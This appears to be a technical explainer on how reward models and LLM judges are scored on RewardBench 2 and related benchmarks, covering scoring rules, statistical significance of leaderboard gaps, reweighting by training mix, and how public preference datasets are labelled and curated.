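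Malik and colleagues scored LLM judges either by showing them all four answers and asking for the best, or by having them rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. They report whichever method worked better for each model. With ratings, a two-way tie for first place earns half a point, a three-way tie a third and a four-way tie a quarter.

Papers differ in how they score LLM judges on RewardBench 2. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts every tie as a miss. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows the four answers in shuffled order and averages three runs. Both leave out the benchmark's Ties domain. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares the right answer with each wrong one in both orders and records a win only if the right answer beats all three. If a judge rates the right answer 8 and the wrong ones 8, 5 and 3, it earns half a point under a rule that splits credit for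 ties, but nothing under a rule that counts ties as misses. Two papers' scores are comparable only if their scoring rules match.

### The ties score

Some prompts have many right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good judge should score them all about equally and well above any wrong answer. Malik and colleagues check for this with two tests. Let c_max and c_min be the highest and lowest scores among the right answers, and w_max the highest score among the wrong ones.

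Test 1: c_min > w_max

Test 2: c_min − w_max > c_max − c_min

A judge passes the first test if every right answer beats every wrong one. It passes the second if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. In outline, the domain score is

ties score = α × share of prompts passing test 1 + (1 − α) × share passing test 2

The published description describes the score as weighted but gives no value for α. The scores below are invented, and brown is the highest-scoring wrong answer.

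| Judge | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Right–wrong gap | Spread of right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | Passes both |
| B | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Passes test 1 only |
| C | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 1.4 | Fails both |

Judge B never prefers a wrong colour, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. But a policy gains 0.8 by changing its answer from violet to red and only 0.4 by changing it from brown to violet. Under PPO or GRPO, training against judge B would therefore push the policy harder towards always saying red than towards being right. Doubling all of a judge's scores would not change the result of either test, so the metric is fair to reward models with different scales. Some ties prompts have 20 or more answers, so the code makes LLM judges rate each answer separately, according to a copy of the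 project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

### Why scores on pairs are higher

Wu and Lu split RewardBench 2 items into pairs, each with the right answer and one wrong answer. Their four small reward models scored between 78% and 88% on these pairs. One of the four, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, scored 85.3%. The same model scores 61.3% on the standard four-way test, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on its model family.

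Most of the gap between pairwise and four-way accuracy can come from the scoring, because a judge passes a four-way item only if it rates the right answer above all three wrong ones. A set of 100 four-way items makes 300 pairs, and a judge with 90% accuracy on pairs gets 30 of them wrong. If those errors fall in 30 different items, the judge scores 70% on the four-way test. If they cluster three to an item, it fails only 10 items and scores 90%. In general, a judge with a pairwise error rate of e has a four-way accuracy between 1 − 3e and 1 − e. If the three comparisons in each item were independent, a judge with 90% accuracy on pairs would score 0.9³, or 73%. Real errors tend to cluster because all three comparisons involve the same right answer, so a judge that underrates it is likely to get more than one wrong.

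*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measured pairwise and best-of-four accuracy on the same data. The best scalar model scored 70.0% on pairs and 49.2% on best-of-four. If its errors on different pairs were independent, its best-of-four score would have been 34%. One LLM judge, which scored answers one at a time, got 43.8% on pairs, below chance, probably because such judges often give two answers the same score, which the formula counts as a miss.

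Wu and Lu's selection of pairs may widen the gap. They left out the ties domain and kept only pairs that at least one of their four models had ranked correctly, which removes the hardest cases. The other five domains would yield 5,289 pairs, but their set has 2,939. The filter is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. If all four models had failed on every missing pair, the Skywork model's accuracy on the full set would be about 47%, which is hard to reconcile with 61.3% on a stricter test. Their percentages are useful for comparing the four models with one another, but not with leaderboard scores.

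Accuracy on pairs matches DPO more closely, while the four-way format is closer to best-of-N. Asking for a full ranking is a stricter test. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, has 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. For the sets of three and four, it records whether the judge picked the best report and whether it ranked them all correctly. Random guessing picks the best of four reports a quarter of the time but gets the full order right only once in 24.

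LLM judges that compare answers in pairs may not produce a consistent ranking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had judges compare every pair of answers within RewardBench 2 items and counted cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle in 5.0% of items and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%. A cycle among the three wrong answers doesn't affect four-way accuracy, but in training it would give the policy contradictory rewards. A scalar reward model can't produce cycles because it gives each answer a single number.

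### What other benchmarks test

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to separate substance from style. In one example, a correct answer says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both correct and incorrect, so a judge usually can't pick the correct one by recognising the stronger model. For chat, the developers used a jailbreak to insert factual errors into correct answers, and people verified both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had a correct and an incorrect answer. The safety domain has 284 harmful prompts and 157 harmless ones that sound alarming, so it can detect judges that reward needless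 refusals. However, the harmful answers come from a different model with its safeguards removed, so a judge could use signs of which model wrote each answer as a clue in those items.

GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each right version is compared with each wrong version, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy averages the three comparisons in which the styles match, "easy" accuracy the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy the three in which the wrong answer does. The easy and hard rows in the earlier comparison of a scalar model with a reasoning judge are averages of this kind. Both rows cover the same questions, so the reasoning judge's lead on hard items suggests that style misled it less. Strong reward models of 2024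 could fall below 50% on hard comparisons, while *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a newer one at 93.5%, so the test now separates the best models less well.

RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios and includes both best-of-N and paired tests. It suits a team that wants to know in which uses a judge is weak. Its prompts come from WildChat, and an LLM decided which answers were better. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with that LLM, and RMB cannot reveal mistakes that the LLM shares with the model being tested.

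*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes cover 20 models and more than 121 languages, and LMArena, which runs the site, reports 6,120 voters. The second part has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, each with 32 answers labelled as correct or incorrect. The models made the errors on their own, and having 32 answers per prompt allows a much harder best-of-N test than having four. Malik and colleagues object that developers use the same tests to evaluate trained policies, so a reward model may look good because its developers tuned it on those tests.

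PPE also uses two metrics for the human votes. Accuracy is the share of votes the judge predicts correctly, and Spearman correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the 20 models matches the voters' ranking. A judge can get many individual votes wrong and still rank the models well, because its errors average out over thousands of answers. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy may matter more for training, where the judge chooses between individual answers.

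JudgeBench pairs an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one on difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It tests whether a judge can follow an argument well enough to find the flaw. LLM judges often favour an answer because it comes first or last, so *Open Rubric System* runs every pair twice with the order swapped and records a tie if the verdicts differ.

| Benchmark | Format | Basis of the labels | Can detect | Cannot detect |
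|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pairs | Mixed older datasets | Gross failures in chat, safety and code | Small differences between good recent judges |
| RewardBench 2 | One right answer in four | Facts, rules and rubrics | Weakness in a particular domain, uneven scoring of equally right answers | Needless refusal, poor taste |
| RM-Bench | Nine paired comparisons per prompt | Correctness and safety | A preference for style over substance | Whether users want a given style |
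| RMB | Pairs and best-of-N | An LLM judge | Weak spots across 49 scenarios | Errors that the labelling judge shares |
| PPE, human votes | Pairs | Users' votes | Disagreement with the average user | Errors that persuade voters |
| PPE, correctness | 32 answers per prompt | Known answers and tests | Failure to find a correct answer among many | Tone, clarity, safety |
| JudgeBench | Pairs | Known answers and tests | Failure to spot a flaw in hard reasoning | Tone, clarity, safety |

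### Accuracy labels and preference labels

An accuracy label depends on a fact or a rule, such as the answer to an equation or the number of words in a summary, while a preference label records which answer somebody liked better. Malik and colleagues chose accuracy labels because preferences are subjective, and a benchmark built on them makes one group's tastes the target for everyone.

Preference labels are also noisy. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite an agreement rate of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a well-known dataset of human preferences. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability

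q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.63 when q is about 0.75. Even a perfect judge would match a single annotator's choice only 75% of the time. A score of 75% could thus be the ceiling on a preference benchmark and still be mediocre on a mathematics benchmark. If the annotators disagree because their tastes differ, no single judge can satisfy them all, however good it is.

The case for preference labels is that most requests to an assistant have no single right answer. RewardBench 2 has no items on whether an answer is kind, clear or well judged for its reader, so a judge could get the top score even if it didn't favor a warm reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation. Preference votes can also reflect faults that benchmark developers didn't think to test for. Accuracy labels are less objective than their name suggests, because the factuality labels in RewardBench 2 depend on two language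 models and the safety labels depend on rubrics written by people.

The choice affects which reward models look best. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the correctness part of PPE and 0.89 with scores on its human votes. But three of the 17 models were deliberately bad, trained on data with the preferences reversed, and any sensible benchmark would rank them last. Without these three, the scores in the paper give correlations of about 0.81 for correctness and 0.46 for human votes. Fourteen related models are a small sample, but the drop suggests that rankings based on the two kinds of label match on which reward models are terrible and much less on which are best. Accuracy benchmarks are therefore the better guide for checkable preference types, and human votes are the better guide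 for taste.

Both kinds of label usually rest on the assumption that one answer is best for everybody. Zhou and Li built *RMGAP* to avoid this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. One task asks for a definition of armed robbery. A terse, formal answer is right for a prompt requesting a precise legal definition, and a chatty one is right for a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

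Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a judge that ranks the four answers in the same order whatever the prompt scores exactly 25% on picking the best and 50% on comparing pairs, the same as guessing. Each prompt also comes in three wordings, and Zhou and Li count a judge as consistent only if it ranks the answers identically for all three. The labels depend on language models to write prompts that call for one answer over the others, and people checked only a random 20% of the tasks.

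## Reading the scores category by category

Judges with similar average scores on RewardBench 2 can differ widely within its six categories. The table below shows eight of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025. Bold marks the best score in each column among all 21.

| Judge | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Focus | Safety | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
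| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 77.6 | **66.3** | **98.4** | 96.7 | 81.2 | **84.1** |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | **87.2** | 72.7 | 54.4 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| LMUnit-Llama-3.1-70B | 84.6 | 71.6 | 48.8 | 97.0 | 90.7 | **90.6** | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | **89.8** | 61.9 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 85.2 | 57.5 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
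| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 76.7 | 67.2 | 37.5 | 91.7 | **96.9** | 81.8 | 75.3 |

The LMUnit models (from the company Contextual AI), the Gemini models and Claude are LLM judges. The others compute a score directly.

Five models lead the six categories. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ("Skywork-V2" from here on) has the highest average score and leads on precise instructions and focus. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B beats it on factuality by 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats it on mathematics by 12.2 points but trails it on focus by 17.9.

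Some categories separate the models much better than others. All 21 models score at least 88% on safety, but scores on precise instructions range from 35.0% to 66.3%, with only six models above 50%.

The lead can also change quickly. The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) listed Gemini 2.5 Flash first when the leaderboard launched in June 2025. The model is seventh in Malik and colleagues' table, which includes models released later.

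### Which gaps are larger than chance

A score on a few hundred items depends partly on which items happened to be in the test. The standard error estimates how far the score would typically move if the developers had drawn a different set of the same kind. For a judge with accuracy p on n items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and for the gap between judges A and B, treated as if each had taken its own separate test, it is

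SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

On the 475 factuality items, LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B scores 2.6 points higher than Skywork-V2, a gap of only 1.2 standard errors. The standard error is √(0.872 × 0.128 / 475), or 1.5 points, for LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B and √(0.846 × 0.154 / 475), or 1.7 points, for Skywork-V2, which combine to 2.3. On the 183 mathematics items, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Skywork-V2 is 12.2 points, or 3.2 standard errors. Their standard errors are 2.2 and 3.1 points, which combine to 3.8.

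The scores of two equally good judges would differ by more than two standard errors about 5% of the time, so researchers often take a gap seriously only if it exceeds two standard errors.

| Category | Items | Comparison | Gap | SE of the gap | Gap ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B over Skywork-V2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Skywork-V2 over Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
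| Mathematics | 183 | Gemini 2.5 Pro over Skywork-V2 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Safety | 450 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 over Skywork-V2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Focus | 495 | Skywork-V2 over Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.9 | 1.9 | 9.6 |

The ties score isn't a plain accuracy, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it.

The claim that no model dominates holds under this test. A dominant model would have no reliable loss in any category, but Skywork-V2 loses to Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics and beats it on focus. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B trails Gemini on mathematics by 17.1 points, or 4.3 standard errors. The list of five category winners is much less certain, because the leads on factuality, precise instructions and safety could all be luck. The safety lead amounts to one prompt out of 450.

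Picking the top model out of 21 after seeing the scores also favours models that got lucky, so a category winner's lead should be more than two standard errors. Gemini's lead on mathematics is large enough. A gap that size would arise by chance about 0.14% of the time in one comparison, and at most about 3% of the time at least once in 20 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash also beats Skywork-V2 on mathematics, by 7.6 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

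### Comparing two judges item by item

The calculation above is for judges that answered different questions, but these judges answered the same ones. Items that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for the other. This shared difficulty moves both scores together and mostly cancels out of the gap between them, so the uncertainty in the gap is usually smaller than the formula gives.

A paired test uses only the items on which the judges disagree. Let b be the number that only judge A gets right and c the number that only judge B gets right. Then

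z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

gives the gap in standard errors. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B gets about 414 factuality items right and Skywork-V2 about 402, so b − c is 12. The percentages don't reveal b + c, which could be almost anything from 12 to 134:

- If the two judges never miss the same item, they disagree on 134 items and z is 1.0.
- If they disagree on 36 items, z is 2.0.
- If Skywork-V2 misses everything that LMUnit misses, they disagree on 12 items and z is 3.5.

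The published scores therefore don't show whether the lead is meaningless or solid. The mathematics result doesn't have this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses about 19 problems and Skywork-V2 about 41, so their results can differ on at most 60, and z is at least 2.8.

A team can often run the paired test without querying any model, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* publishes the results of AI tests item by item. Its data for Malik and colleagues' benchmark cover 1,824 items and 188 judges. About 2% of the entries are fractions, because tied ratings receive split credit. To include those, the team can subtract one judge's score from the other's on every item, then divide the average difference by its standard error.

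### Scores from 2026

Later papers update parts of the 2025 table. *Beyond Rubrics* tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model, on every category except ties, first with a plain prompt and then with a "skill" for each category. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, written by a model, on how to compare answers and what to prioritize. The researchers developed each skill on 100 of the category's items and tested it on the rest.

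| Category | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with skill | Skywork-V2, 2025 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 45.0 | 76.1 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 70.7 | 84.7 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 68.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.4 |
| Average of five | 68.3 | 86.8 | 84.7 |

With the skills, the general model still leads on mathematics and trails on focus, as in 2025. Only the focus gap, at about four standard errors, is clearly larger than chance. The other gaps are less certain because setting aside 100 items per category left only 83 for mathematics and 60 for precise instructions. The comparison also favours DeepSeek, which had instructions developed on the benchmark's own items, while Skywork-V2 had no such instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026) still ranks Skywork-V2 second in a comparison of reward models on RewardBench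 2, with a score of 84.1.

The ranking of newer general models also changes from one dataset to the next. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes results for five of them on six preference datasets, and each leads or ties for the lead on at least one. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores highest on Nectar (69.0%, against 62.6% for the runner-up) and lowest on PPE-BoK (63.0%, against 80.9% for Kimi-K3). On two other datasets, all five score within two points of one another, so their order means little.

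*JudgeProfile* also reports accuracy after a reweighting step meant to steer the judges' preferences. On the MT-Human dataset, this step raised the five models' accuracy from between 62.6% and 72.8% to between 79.9% and 81.4%, so reweighting mattered more than the choice of model.

The ranking of judges can change even within a single task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 98.0% at classifying answers as accurate or not, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 97.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 96.2%. Its lead comes from the items labelled ambiguous, where it scores 83.0% and GPT-5.5 scores 63.1%. GPT-5.5 does better on items labelled "nearly agree", making one error to gpt-oss-120b's twelve.

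*RightDiff* (2026) introduces a generative reward model that lists the differences between two answers before judging them. The paper compares 16 judges on the eight categories of the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, and seven of them lead at least one category. JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B has the most uneven scores, with the best RM-Bench score on mathematics (86.4%) and the worst on chat (54.2%).

Other leads in that comparison are weakly supported. RightDiff's larger model beats the best competing model on RM-Bench chat by 3.3 points, but that category has only 129 prompts, according to *Patterning in Practice*. The comparison also leaves out Skywork-V2, which makes the field look more evenly divided than it is. Skywork-V2 scores 92.8% overall on RM-Bench in *Skill-RM*, while the best model *RightDiff* lists scores 76.1%.

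There is some evidence that one model can lead across whole benchmarks even if it loses in particular categories. In their work on diffusion reward models, Wang and colleagues list overall scores from five benchmarks, with PPE split into its two parts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a close relative of Skywork-V2, has the highest score in all six columns, though the comparison omits the newer general models. Further down the list, the order changes between benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B beats the diffusion model DRM-Multi-8B by 76.7 to 65.6 on RewardBench 2 but loses to it by 53.4 to 78.0 on RMB.

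Category scores also apply only to the version of the judge that was tested. *VERA* (2026) describes a judge built on Qwen3-8B that, after several rounds of further training, got only 49.6% of held-out RewardBench 2 safety items right. Retraining on 300 selected items raised this to 86.9%, while the judge's accuracy on a general set of human preferences went from 66.4% to 65.2%. A team tracking only the general score would have missed the change in safety accuracy.

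### Reweighting by the training prompts

RewardBench 2 gives every category the same weight, which matches almost no real training run. A team can instead weight each category by the share of its own prompts that belong there. For a mix of 60% mathematics, 20% factuality and 20% precise instructions, the scores are

Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.6 × 89.8 + 0.2 × 75.5 + 0.2 × 61.9 = 81.4

Skywork-V2: 0.6 × 77.6 + 0.2 × 84.6 + 0.2 × 66.3 = 76.7

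For 60% safety, 20% factuality and 20% focus, they are

Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.6 × 88.1 + 0.2 × 75.5 + 0.2 × 80.5 = 84.1

Skywork-V2: 0.6 × 96.7 + 0.2 × 84.6 + 0.2 × 98.4 = 94.6

Gemini scores higher on the mathematics-heavy mix and Skywork-V2 on the safety-heavy mix, but Gemini's lead is less certain. When the weights are also applied to the standard errors, Gemini leads by 1.8 standard errors, because most of the weight falls on a category with only 183 items. Skywork-V2 leads by more than eight standard errors.

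If factuality and precise instructions split the remainder evenly, Gemini comes out ahead once mathematics makes up more than about 36% of the prompts. A team with 60% mathematics needn't worry about small errors in its count, but a team with 40% is close enough to the threshold that it should treat the two judges as level.

The weights should cover only the prompts that the judge will score. Gemini's main advantage is in mathematics, where a team is least likely to need a model as judge. If a verifier handles the mathematics in the first mix, the rest is half factuality and half precise instructions, and Skywork-V2 wins by 75.5 to 68.7. If a program checks the instructions too, only factuality is left, and LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B has the highest score, with Skywork-V2 close behind and Gemini about 12 points back.

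Reweighting can't help with prompts that have no matching category, such as code, creative writing and agent tasks. Using the overall score instead can be misleading. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, InternLM2-7B-reward scores 53.4% on RewardBench 2, about 31 points below Skywork-V2. Yet on the personal preferences that Ma and colleagues test, it beats Skywork-V2 on lifestyle (71.7% to 67.0%) and society (75.0% to 71.9%), and is less than a point behind on arts.

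### What the average leaves out

Because each category counts for a sixth of the average, a category with few items can decide the ranking. Skywork-V2 leads LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B by 2.0 points overall, but nearly all of that lead comes from the 160 precise-instruction items. Without them, the two average 87.7 and 87.6. The 2.0-point lead is also only about 1.4 standard errors. Counting every item equally would change other places in the ranking. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76.7 to 79.5 on the published average but would lead it by 83.0 to 80.4.

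The scores for LLM judges are also somewhat inflated, because each is the better result of two prompts. A team that needs each answer rated separately may be looking at a score from the prompt that asked for the best of four. Malik and colleagues note that providers' content filters may have blocked some requests to models such as Gemini and Claude, so these models' safety scores may instead be too low.

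The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 28 points on safety and 31 on precise instructions from better instructions alone. But more guidance can also lower scores. When *Beyond Rubrics* had the same model write a new rubric for each prompt, its safety score fell from 68.0% to 60.9%. How a paper runs the test can matter just as much. RRM-32B, a generative reward model, scores 70.1% on RewardBench 2 in *Skill-RM* and 60.2% in *Beyond Rubrics*. The lower figure omits the ties category, but even a perfect ties score would raise it only to 66.9%.

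The average also doesn't reflect size or cost. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B has nine times as many parameters as Skywork-V2, a large increase in size for a factuality lead of 2.6 points that may be due to chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, half the size of Skywork-V2, averages 75.5, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 75.4.

The cost of an LLM judge depends heavily on how the team uses it. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* measured this on 1,753 RewardBench 2 items. Adding grading criteria to the prompt and combining several scores from the same model raised accuracy by 13.5 points to 85.8%, at 1.3 times the original cost. A smaller model with criteria and eight scores per answer matched the 81.5% accuracy of the full-sized model with eight scores and no criteria, at about a quarter of the cost.

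## Checking the preference data behind a reward model

The preference pairs used to train a scalar reward model can often explain its category scores. They can also reveal weaknesses that no benchmark covers, and sometimes give a reason to distrust a high score.

### Who labels the pairs

Every way of choosing the winner in a pair has its own bias. Crowd workers compared the answers in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute the low quality of such early datasets to limited quality controls and answers from weak models in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Crowd workers can say which answer reads better, but most can't check a proof or an unfamiliar fact, so their labels probably reward some answers that only look right.

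Experts can check more than other annotators can. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's 2025 dataset, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, or fluency to judge answers in other languages. Three to five of the more than 6,400 annotators compared each pair of responses. They could search the web but not consult a language model.

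Expert labels also reflect the instructions the experts were given. NVIDIA asked its code annotators to consider whether programs had enough comments, so a reward model trained on their labels may favour commented code even when the user doesn't want it. Labels can also vary with the company that recruits the annotators. Those from Translated, who handled the multilingual pairs, gave more near-ties than Scale AI's, who usually had a clear favourite. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may train annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

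Chat site users vote on answers to their own questions. Their votes are a good record of what users like, but nobody checks the voters' facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes had the highest accuracy on PPE's human votes (69.4%), which come from the same site, but scored only 58.4% on RM-Bench, where style and correctness often conflict.

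A stronger language model can label pairs far more cheaply. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback in 2023, so reward models trained on it inherit GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 scores 86.0% on the original RewardBench, and it tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to respond like it, higher than others. OpenAI's terms also limit some commercial uses of GPT-4's labels.

A reward model can also label the preference data used to train another. ArmoRM chose the preferred answers in Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers. It often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suspected a bias in ArmoRM and lowered some of its scores by hand before selecting pairs.

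Developers can use a verifier to pair an answer that passes with one that fails. The labels contain the verifier's errors, and they exist only for prompts that a verifier can check. Developers can also use a rule to choose the winner. WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, marks each prompt as harmful or harmless and each answer as a refusal or not. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the refusal for harmful prompts and the helpful answer for harmless ones. These pairs teach a reward model when to refuse, but not how to word a refusal.

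### The main public datasets

| Dataset | Size | Source of labels | Domains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 170,000 pairs | Crowd workers | Helpfulness and harmlessness, English only | Noisy labels, weak answers, simple prompts |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | About 64,000 prompts with four answers each | GPT-4 | General requests, English only | GPT-4's errors and tastes |
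| Tulu 3 mixture, 8B version (2024) | About 270,000 pairs | Mainly an LLM judge | General requests and instruction following | The LLM judge's errors and tastes |
| Skywork 80K (2024) | 81,973 pairs, later about 77,000 | ArmoRM 73%, people 17%, GPT-4 10% | Mostly mathematics, code and general questions, some safety | Very little creative writing |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | 40,476 pairs | Specialists | General 46%, code 22%, multilingual 20%, science 12% | No unsafe prompts |
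| SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | LLMs and reward models, guided by human labels | Information 40%, code 33%, advice 11%, mathematics 8% | Outsiders could not inspect it at release |

HH-RLHF, whose annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time, is now mainly of historical interest. Skywork's developers trained a reward model on only the dataset's harmlessness and red-teaming pairs, and it matched 41.9% of PPE's human votes, which is worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the safer answer to a harmful request is often the less helpful one, and the model learned to prefer less helpful answers to ordinary questions too.

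Ai2 built the Tulu 3 mixtures to train its own policies, with a version for each model size. In the same tests, the reward model trained on the 8B version averaged 68.7% across seven benchmarks. Training on the best single public dataset gave 69.4%, and training on all of them combined gave 68.9%, so combining the datasets did not improve on the best one alone.

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach with the Skywork 80K set. They began with about 378,000 pairs, 93% of them from Magpie. They kept the top 30% of Magpie's mathematics and code pairs, ranked by ArmoRM score, and the top 10% of its other pairs. Mathematics therefore makes up at least 36% of the final set, while the Magpie part has only 794 creative writing pairs.

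They also found that adding all the difficult safety pairs hurt the model's general accuracy more than it helped safety, so they kept only the safety pairs that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly. This improved safety scores with little loss elsewhere, but it left out the pairs that could have corrected the earlier model's safety mistakes.

### Curating 40 million pairs

SynPref-40M, the dataset behind Skywork-V2, combines pairs from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models. To organise the first batch, the developers had LLMs describe each pair: its task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge that pair.

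The first stage started from the Skywork 80K set and ran for eight rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs that LLMs have labelled, and test it on pairs that people have labelled.
2. Search the unverified pool for pairs similar to those the model finds hard. If the model gives the human-preferred answer a probability p of winning, the search returns eight pairs when p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A wrongly ranked pair thus brings in eight new ones, while a pair ranked correctly with 90% confidence brings in one.
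3. Ask several LLMs to label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Each LLM judges a pair several times, and the developers combine the verdicts.
4. Add the new labels to the training set, and any new human labels to the test set.

Annotators could use search engines and LLMs but had to make the final decision themselves. They had to search the web when a choice depended on facts and have an LLM run the code when it depended on a program.

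This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions without human labelling. The developers kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and otherwise had LLMs judge the pair again. They also checked the labels with a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. They kept about 26 million pairs. For an experimental model, they also added discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped.

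The developers tested the first stage on an early version of the dataset. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks after the eighth round.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Labels filtered by LLMs and a reward model, no human guidance | 74.2 |
| Labels filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with their labels swapped | 83.0 |

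Human guidance added 4.8 points here. Reversing the labels on the discarded pairs added another 4.0, which suggests that many public pairs had the wrong winner. Reversing labels without human guidance added almost nothing (74.5). Another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

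Most of the benefit of human labelling came from the tools and instructions. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. Giving them the LLMs' descriptions of each pair as well raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search and LLM assistance, raised it to 74.2. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before curation, so the 0.4-point gain from the first method may not be real.

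The final labels still contain errors. People who checked a sample from the second stage agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had swapped.

The human effort was modest for a dataset this large. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the labels cost roughly $8,000 to $84,000, not counting the cost of running the LLMs. A team that needs better data for one preference type could afford a smaller version of the same process.

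### How often annotators disagree

People often disagree about which answer is better, even when they are paying attention. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the unfiltered individual labels in two datasets. In MultiPref, where four people judged each of 10,000 pairs, annotators split over the winner in 39% of pairs, leaving aside those where everyone saw at most a slight difference. In HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, annotators split in 24%.

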